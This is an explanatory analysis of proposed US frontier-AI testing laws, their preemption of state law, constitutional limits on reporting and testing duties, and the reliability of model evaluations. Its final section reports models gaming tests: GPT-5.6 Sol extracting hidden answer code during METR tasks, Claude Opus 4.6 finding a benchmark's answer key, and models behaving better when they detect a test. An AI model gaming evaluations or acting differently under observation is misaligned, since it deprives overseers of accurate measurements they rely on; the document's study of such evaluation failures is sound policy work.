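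Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications, and to describe each model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

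The review would last 30 days, and the agency could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. This is the strongest release condition in the three bills because the government's findings would affect what the developer may do.

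If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Suppose Alder submitted its model on 1 March and the NSA extended the review. If the agency had still not finished by 30 April, Alder could release the model with no testing beyond its 200 virology questions. The 1976 chemicals law also let a company start making a new chemical if the EPA did nothing during the notice period. Since 2016, the EPA has had to reach a decision first. Allowing release after a missed deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but an agency with too few testers would let models through unexamined.

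Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good argument when the tests use classified information about weapons, but a weaker one for other dangers, such as deception, where the expertise may be outside government.

Companies could probably challenge the NSA's findings in court even if they are called "recommendations." In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed a challenge to a wildlife agency's formally advisory opinion because it had legal consequences for another agency's decision. A recommendation that a company must follow before selling its product would have legal consequences too. However, judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

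### Other bills

Several other bills deal with dangerous models without requiring an evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could then order emergency action. The bill responded to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that incident. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to others, whereas the break-in began during a test involving an unreleased model.

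Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) would create a reporting duty. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill, which would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. A draft from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes an "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", a name Hawley and Blumenthal also use for their program.

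### Outlines and company drafts

On 7 October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI regulation that would create a mandated evaluation standard. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would test the models continuously. Independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested that national security experts might test whether models help with weapons, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

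The principles contain no legislative text, so they leave open what would happen if NIST were late and who could stop a release. The aide expected enforcement provisions to come out of discussions and mentioned possible civil or criminal penalties. Senator Mark Warner's July framework likewise proposes a NIST-led process to test and verify models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own proposals. Both would have to obey the resulting law, so they have an interest in its details. A developer may sincerely want mandatory testing and still prefer rules that match what it already does, override stricter state laws or cost smaller rivals more.

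Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing in June, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The company's draft bill of October would require testing and let a federal judge decide whether to halt a dangerous model. Giving the decision to a judge would answer some of the objections to an official's emergency order. But if the government was slow, the model would stay on the market until a judge acted.

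OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable public reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate" for government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. If the methods were still missing when the duties began, developers would have little to comply with. The procurement gate could keep a model out of federal agencies, but it would not stop the model's public release.

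| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of duty | If the government is late | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Release condition (taking part in federal tests) | Unclear | No official because of a bad result |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Reporting and self-set duties, plus licensed assessment of the largest developers | Releases continue, but licensed assessments may not start | The Commerce Secretary in an emergency, or a judge enforcing a framework |
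| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November 2026 | Release condition (NSA review and recommendations) | The developer may release | The NSA, through its recommendations |
| Cantwell's principles | Published 7 October 2026, with no bill text | Mandated evaluation standard | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal, not introduced by early November | Testing duty | The model stays available until a judge acts | A federal judge |

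### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

Federal law can displace, or "preempt", state law on the same subject. President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. He also asked the FCC to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

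The order did not displace any state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect in California three weeks later. The Constitution gives federal statutes and treaties priority over state law but does not mention presidential orders. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts follow an international judgment, because Congress had not given him that power. An agency's regulations can override state law only on subjects Congress has put under that agency's control, and no statute clearly gives the FCC control over AI safety.

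The task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution. Constitutional objections, including the claim that one state may not burden the national market, are a separate question. The day after Trump signed the order, Lieu's office said only Congress could create a national framework that preempts state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported.

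### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The June draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would preempt state laws on fewer subjects, but with no end date.

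The sponsors argue that developers need one national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters contrasts uniform safety standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". State laws are fairly similar so far because New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, but states that pass laws later might not.

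Congress can override state rules if it gives private companies a federal right to be free of them. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), a case about sports betting, that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to legislate. Section 9 would probably survive a challenge under *Murphy* because it accompanies federal duties for developers and protects them from additional state duties.

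The wording could also let California argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", because they were in force before the federal bill. The summary suggests that the sponsors meant otherwise. If the sponsors are right, section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duty to have a safety framework would begin a year later. During that year, there might be no law requiring a large developer to follow its framework.

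Section 9 might also leave the strongest kind of state law untouched. Requiring a developer to run a particular test itself, or to hold back a model that fails, is different from requiring disclosure, an outside audit or incident reports, so a state could claim that it was still free to pass a law like SB 1047. Developers would answer that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole, and judges would have to decide with little guidance from the text.

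On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a different approach. It would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does and displace weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". A week later, she had not released bill text.

A federal floor needs a way to decide which law is stronger. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is weaker than the 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. But Illinois's audit is broader than the federal one because it covers public reports and misleading statements as well as the framework. Trahan's bill would have to specify whether judges should compare whole statutes or individual provisions.

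### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The change in Congress favours stricter proposals. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants independently verified safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

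The FRONTIER Act may lose some Republican support over a federal floor. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build more capable AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, has said he wants "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, but he also wants a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

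Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. They will also need President Trump's signature, and he has so far preferred voluntary testing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

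## Which constitutional rights limit a duty to report or a duty to test in the United States?

The US Constitution limits how legislators can write a duty to report safety tests or to perform them, but it rules out neither. The First Amendment matters most because it protects the freedom to stay silent as well as the freedom to speak. A company can challenge a reporting duty as compelled speech, whereas a duty to run a test mainly regulates what the company does. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a law requiring developers to evaluate frontier models. The closest precedents concern social media, drug prices, encryption software, cigarettes and pork.

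### Three tests for compelled speech

Judges apply one of three tests to a law that compels speech, depending mainly on whether the speech is commercial.

| Test | When judges use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The law compels commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
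| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | The law regulates other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels a particular message outside commerce | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Commercial speech usually means speech that only proposes a sale, but courts also apply the label to contract negotiations and product warnings. The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer, Philip Zauderer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose those possible costs because he had little constitutional interest in withholding a plain fact about his services.

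The think tank AEI published a critique arguing that judges should not extend *Zauderer*, a rule about misleading advertisements, to other disclosures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, takes the opposite view, and in 2019 it applied *Zauderer* to a Berkeley requirement that shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. In a 2018 case about notices in pregnancy clinics, the Supreme Court said it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings.

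### Two California laws that the Ninth Circuit blocked

The legal test a court applies can decide a case. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to send the attorney general two reports a year on how they moderated content. Each report had to state whether and how the company defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and give figures for the posts it had flagged. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. A district judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand.

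In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith applied strict scrutiny on appeal and ordered a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while a case continues. California had argued that the law only required transparency. Smith responded by asking, "transparency into what?" He wrote that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were a different kind of speech. A definition of hate speech reveals a view on a heated political question. California didn't argue that the reports could pass strict scrutiny.

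The same three judges had decided a case about risk assessments 19 days earlier. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess each new service that children were likely to use. The businesses had to consider whether the service's design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, write a plan with a timetable for reducing the risks, and give the assessments to the attorney general on request.

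This looks much like a duty to evaluate an AI model before release. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith treated the assessments as compelled speech, even though the state would keep them confidential. He reasoned that a business can't estimate a child's chance of seeing harmful material without first deciding which material is harmful, and that the plan to reduce the risk would make the business censor that material for the state. He applied strict scrutiny again and upheld the injunction against the assessments. In March 2025, the Northern District of California granted NetChoice, the trade association that had sued, a second preliminary injunction (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2025).

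### Does a catastrophic-risk report resemble these reports?

Eric Goldman, a law professor who filed a brief in the case, expected the ruling to threaten AI laws too. In his blog post *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), he called risk assessments a fashionable "pro-censorship regulatory tool" and predicted that the decision would help invalidate them.

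The opinion is narrower. Smith wrote that making businesses measure certain risks and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem". He objected that this law concerned the risk of children seeing disfavoured speech. He contrasted the law with a California privacy rule that makes companies count and disclose customers' requests to delete their data.

A report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen concerns physical danger from a company's own product, so it is closer to a safety disclosure than to a definition of hate speech. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a warning that California required for glyphosate, a weedkiller, partly because scientists disagreed about whether it caused cancer. SB 53 does not make developers repeat the state's opinion in that way, because they write the reports themselves.

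But a catastrophic-risk report usually contains judgements as well as facts. Alder's conclusion that the risk is low is a judgement, unlike its score of 31%. A developer that considers loss of control a fantasy may object to describing its approach to that risk at all. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish its justification for changing its framework, which resembles the "reasons" that troubled Smith in *X Corp*. A court might therefore apply the middle test to these parts of a report, and the state would have a good chance of passing it, since preventing mass deaths is plainly a substantial interest.

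The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) helps the states because it upheld an Oregon law that made drug companies report pricing information to the state. The judges classed the reports as commercial speech because they gave economic information about particular products on the market. They did not decide whether the *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* test applied. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, in the newsletter Part of the Appeal, interprets the decision as limiting strict scrutiny of reports to the government to those that require a political or ideological statement. The industry's trade group, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

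*Stolfi* supports SB 53's public release reports better than its summaries of risks from internal use. Nobody can buy a model that a company keeps for its own staff, so those summaries don't describe a product for sale. California might have to defend the summary requirement on other grounds, such as the long tradition of confidential reports to safety regulators.

California's climate disclosure laws offer another comparison. One requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to report on their climate-related financial risks. In *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, a federal judge in the Central District of California refused to block either law. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk-report law during an appeal but not the emissions law. That temporary order did not settle whether either law was valid, but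 it fits the pattern that governments can more easily require companies to disclose figures than assessments.

All of these rulings come from courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California but not New York or Illinois. Judges in those states may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

The first important ruling on an AI transparency law concerned training data, not safety. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued, claiming that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague.

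On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes his order at length. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data. Bernal saw nothing in the law that was meant to change what xAI's models tell people.

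Bernal applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, which makes the law harder to defend. Later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law demanded more than it needed to. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he also criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

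Bernal refused emergency relief but did not rule that the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v. Bonta* therefore overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which had not ruled by late July. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared the summaries to ingredient labels and asked the court to apply *Zauderer*. xAI had argued that it had no economic motive to publish them. The brief answered that few companies want to publish unwelcome facts about their products, and tobacco companies still have to print health warnings.

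A ruling for California would help to protect safety-reporting requirements, but it wouldn't settle whether they are constitutional. A risk assessment is less factual than a list of data sources, which may make it harder to justify requiring one, but California has a stronger interest in preventing a catastrophe than in helping customers compare training data.

### Is a testing duty a speech regulation at all?

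Laws often regulate conduct that people carry out with words. A crash test produces a written report and a drug trial involves interviews, but legal arguments about them rarely involve free speech. An uplift study with novices looks much the same. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made universities admit military recruiters on equal terms. Complying also meant sending some emails and posting notices, but the Court considered this compelled speech "plainly incidental" to the regulation of conduct.

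A developer can respond that the First Amendment protects its product because it consists of code and text. The argument began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and the government required an export licence. In 1999 two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that source code, which programmers can read, was speech when cryptographers used it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. They stressed that they were not treating all software as speech. *Bernstein* is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

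The next year, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. But because code also makes a computer do something, the court told the lower court to apply an intermediate test to regulation of that function. This distinction favours testing laws, because a rule about whether a model can break into a hospital's computers concerns what the model does rather than the ideas its programmers express.

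Mark and Scher (2025) apply this reasoning to the parts of a model in *Governing AI R&D* and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights, because people don't read the weights' billions of numbers as a message. They also think it protects text that people produce using a model as a tool, but gives the model itself no rights. These conclusions are predictions, and both authors work for organisations concerned with dangerous AI.

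Courts have only begun to consider whether a model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion LegalTech made a related claim in its lawsuit over the Fable 5 directive, that a model and its answers are "informational materials". No court ruled on that claim.

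Even if the First Amendment protects a model's output, a duty to test that output doesn't forbid anyone from producing or reading it. A developer would have a better chance of defeating a test that scored a model's opinions. An American court would almost certainly strike down a test like China's, which checks for violations of "socialist core values". A test of whether a model manipulates voters would also be hard to defend, because political persuasion is protected speech. Tests of whether a model helps with pathogens or attacks on computer systems would be much easier to defend.

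### Release conditions and prior restraint

A release condition faces the most serious First Amendment challenge because it could be treated as a prior restraint, which is an official order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint.

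In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He thought mistakenly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether he was right. The case shows that a judge may accept a restraint on dangerous technical information, but it is a weak basis for a permanent licensing system.

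Mark and Scher distinguish these classic prior restraints from administrative ones, in which a company submits something to an agency for approval. Courts have allowed some administrative restraints with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and that the court must rule promptly. In 2002 the Court held that a city did not need all these safeguards for permits to hold events in its parks, because the permit rules did not depend on what people would say there.

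An AI release condition could fall on either side of that line. A rule that blocks the release of any model capable of operating hacking tools on its own would resemble the park permits. A rule that blocks a model's release because it explains how to make a pathogen would depend on the content of the model's answers. In the second case, the developer would argue for strict scrutiny, and the government would have to explain why filters or limited access were not enough.

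Mark and Scher think courts will probably let governments require approval for model releases even if the First Amendment protects models. That prediction is reasonable if the law sets clear criteria and short deadlines and gives developers quick access to a judge. The American AI Security Act's 60-day limit on federal review would help defend the Act in court. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be more vulnerable to a challenge because it sets no time limit on testing. The FRONTIER Act's delay of court review for provisional orders could also be challenged.

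One recent precedent helps the government. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that would shut down TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, because Congress was concerned about foreign access to data and not about particular messages. But the law targeted control by a foreign adversary, so the case gives less support to requiring every large American developer to get a licence.

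### Is a stronger duty always easier to challenge?

Suppose one state orders Alder to publish a report on whether its model spreads "harmful misinformation", and another orders it to run a specified uplift study on pathogens and send the score to a regulator in confidence. The second duty is stricter because it specifies the test, while the first sets only the subject of the report. But a court would probably strike down the first because it makes Alder take a position on a political question. The second mainly requires Alder to run an experiment, and the score it must disclose is factual.

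If the second state also required Alder to publish an essay on whether society should accept the risk from its model, that duty would be easier to challenge than the duty to run the experiment. A court can often strike down one provision of a law and keep the rest, so the testing duty might remain in force without the publication duty.

Banning the model until the regulator approved its score would add a prior restraint problem that neither of the original laws had. A mandated evaluation can therefore, depending on its subject, be constitutionally safer than a reporting duty, but a release condition is usually riskier than a duty to run the same test.

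### When the government wants access to the model

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of business premises and records. Whether testing a model counts as a search depends on how officials get access. If a model is already on sale, an official can open an account and ask it questions like any other customer. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that an undercover officer did not conduct a search by entering a bookshop and buying magazines. But courts would probably consider it a search if the government ordered a company to hand over unreleased weights or let officials into its systems.

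The most useful precedent is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to the police on demand, and made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty.

This review can be quite simple. An agency may issue a written demand, called an administrative subpoena, without evidence that the company has broken the law. The company can ask a judge to reject the demand as irrelevant or too burdensome, and must comply if it loses. An AI law could work the same way, giving companies a few days to object and making an exception for emergencies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's demands for code and weights would be safer from constitutional challenge if the bill explicitly let companies contest them before complying.

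The government might instead argue that AI is a "closely regulated" industry, which officials can sometimes inspect without a warrant or prior review. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Frontier AI may be dangerous enough to be added eventually, but it is subject to little of the detailed regulation that usually supports the claim.

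A law can avoid most of these problems by requiring the developer to run the test and report the result. In 1974 the Supreme Court rejected a Fourth Amendment challenge by banks to a rule that made them report large cash transactions. A broad duty to test may therefore raise a smaller Fourth Amendment problem than a narrow government power to inspect.

### Trade secrets in test results

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto's secrets were health, safety and environmental data it had submitted to the EPA to get its pesticides approved, so the case closely resembles a dispute over AI evaluations.

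The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as secret, so using or disclosing that data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. From 1978, the law specified in advance how the EPA might use and disclose companies' data. A company that submitted data on those terms in return for permission to sell a pesticide could not claim that the government had taken it. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but couldn't stop the programme.

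A state can't always avoid a takings claim by announcing that it will publish what companies report. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and let officials publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a divided federal appeals court struck down the requirement. Publication would have destroyed the companies' trade secrets, and the lead opinion did not accept that being allowed to keep selling cigarettes was a fair exchange.

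AI law could follow either case. A developer seeking a federal licence for a model that might be dangerous would be in a position like Monsanto's. A company that a state suddenly required to publish its methods in order to continue doing business would be more like Philip Morris. A licensing law may therefore withstand a trade-secret claim better than a law that only requires disclosure, even though the licensing law is weaker under the First Amendment.

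States have won the recent cases so far. FindLaw reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's drug-price law, which lets the state publish some trade secrets when the public interest requires it, against both takings and speech claims. xAI told the court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" its trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology noted that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the hearing, which brings the claim close to *Reilly*, but Bernal still refused the injunction.

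Legislators can avoid most takings claims by keeping sensitive results confidential, as SB 53 does when it lets developers redact trade secrets. If Alder gave a regulator its 200 virology questions in confidence, it would keep most of their value. If the regulator published them, competitors could use them and other developers could train their models on the answers.

### How vague can a safety standard be?

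Due process requires a law to tell people what it forbids and to give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts allow more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law or laws that affect speech, partly because companies can get advice and an agency can clarify the rules.

The word "reasonable" in a law should usually be precise enough to be constitutional. Negligence law has relied on it for generations, and in 1913 the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under a competition law that made people judge which restraints on trade were unreasonable. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law that asked judges to estimate the risk of an imaginary, typical version of a crime, but said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A ban on releasing a particular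 model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass deaths seems closer to the laws the Court did not doubt.

"State of the art" is harder to apply to AI because the methods change quickly and experts disagree about which are best. A company fined for choosing the wrong one of two respected elicitation methods could fairly complain. Alder would have less reason to complain, because no expert would defend counting refusals as evidence of ignorance, and a company that clearly breaks a rule generally can't escape it by pointing to harder cases. An agency could reduce the uncertainty further by publishing examples of acceptable tests.

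Bernal took a similarly practical approach in the xAI case. He thought "high-level summary" might be unclear on its own, but that the non-exhaustive list of twelve topics explained it. He also noted that xAI argued the law should have defined "dataset" but used the word with ease throughout its complaint.

Due process also requires a fair procedure when the government takes away something a company is legally entitled to. Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify what a developer becomes entitled to under an approval system, and when. A developer with an approved model on the market would normally deserve notice and a hearing before the government withdrew it. In an emergency, officials could act first but would have to hold the hearing promptly afterward.

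### State laws and the national market

Under a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or place excessive burdens on interstate trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Courts have inferred this rule from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. It limits only states, so it would not affect a federal testing law.

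The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces, even if the farm was in another state. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers admitted that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that California was not allowed to pass a law that in practice regulated farming across the country.

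All nine justices rejected a near-automatic ban on state laws with such effects. They split over an older test that weighs a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits. Most kept some form of it, but the producers still lost. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs.

*Ross* helps states that want to require AI evaluations. SB 53 covers large developers wherever they are based, and a state can say that it is setting conditions for models its residents use. If California can regulate how an Iowa farmer houses pigs whose pork is sold in California, it can probably ask how a Texas company tested a model before releasing it in California. A few evaluations also cost little compared with training the model.

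Two kinds of state law would still be vulnerable. The first is a law that regulates development or internal use by a company that operates entirely in another state and releases nothing locally. *Ross* concerned sales in California, and the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. The second is a law that conflicts with another state's law. If Illinois required a developer to publish its test questions and New York required it to keep them secret, no single public release could satisfy both. The existing laws avoid this conflict because their requirements are so similar.

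The Ninth Circuit did not rule on these arguments in either of its 2024 decisions. X Corp. included a Commerce Clause claim in its complaint but did not rely on it when asking for an injunction. In *NetChoice*, the court did not need to decide the claims about the Commerce Clause, vagueness and unreasonable searches.

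## Are evaluations reliable enough to be written into law?

Some dangerous-capability evaluations are reliable enough to show that a model can do a particular harmful thing, but no current evaluation can certify that a model is safe. Alignment evaluations provide weaker evidence, because models can often tell a test from real use and may behave better during the test. A law can still require both kinds, but its drafters need to allow for how each can fail.

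### What a legal standard needs from a test

A test needs four things before a government can build a legal standard on it:

- a defined object, so that everyone tests the same thing
- repeatable results, so that two competent laboratories get roughly the same answer
- a known relation to harm, so that a bad score means real danger
- a pass mark that the government can defend in court.

The American airbag rule in the *Chrysler* case failed for lack of repeatable results.

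### Dangerous-capability evaluations

The easiest problem to fix is defining what is being tested. The laws apply to a "model", but testers measure a model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that an assessment must cover the whole configured system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, notes that developers can also improve a model's abilities by using more computation when it answers, which a threshold based on training computation does not count. A legal standard could deal with this by specifying the version, the tools and the amount of computation allowed.

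Getting repeatable results is harder. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research institute that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR sets a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the length of task the model would complete half the time.

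METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
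| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a law treated any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, as dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold if testers counted cheating as failure, and above it under either of the other two scoring rules. A lawyer could defend any of the three rules. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding hidden answers is a skill that could also help an attacker.

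METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but a court could not reproduce it by rerunning the test.

Other tests have had similar problems. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, point out that the model got around the test with the same research ability the test was meant to measure.

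### Do good test scores mean real danger?

Models now outperform experts on some written tests of biology, but that doesn't show they can help a novice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on this question. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

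The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

However, the trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling.

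So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard sample-size formula, it would have needed more than 600 participants, about four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance. The results also came out six months after the trial ended, when developers had already released newer models. If a law required this kind of evidence before each release, developers would have to produce something that none of them has produced yet.

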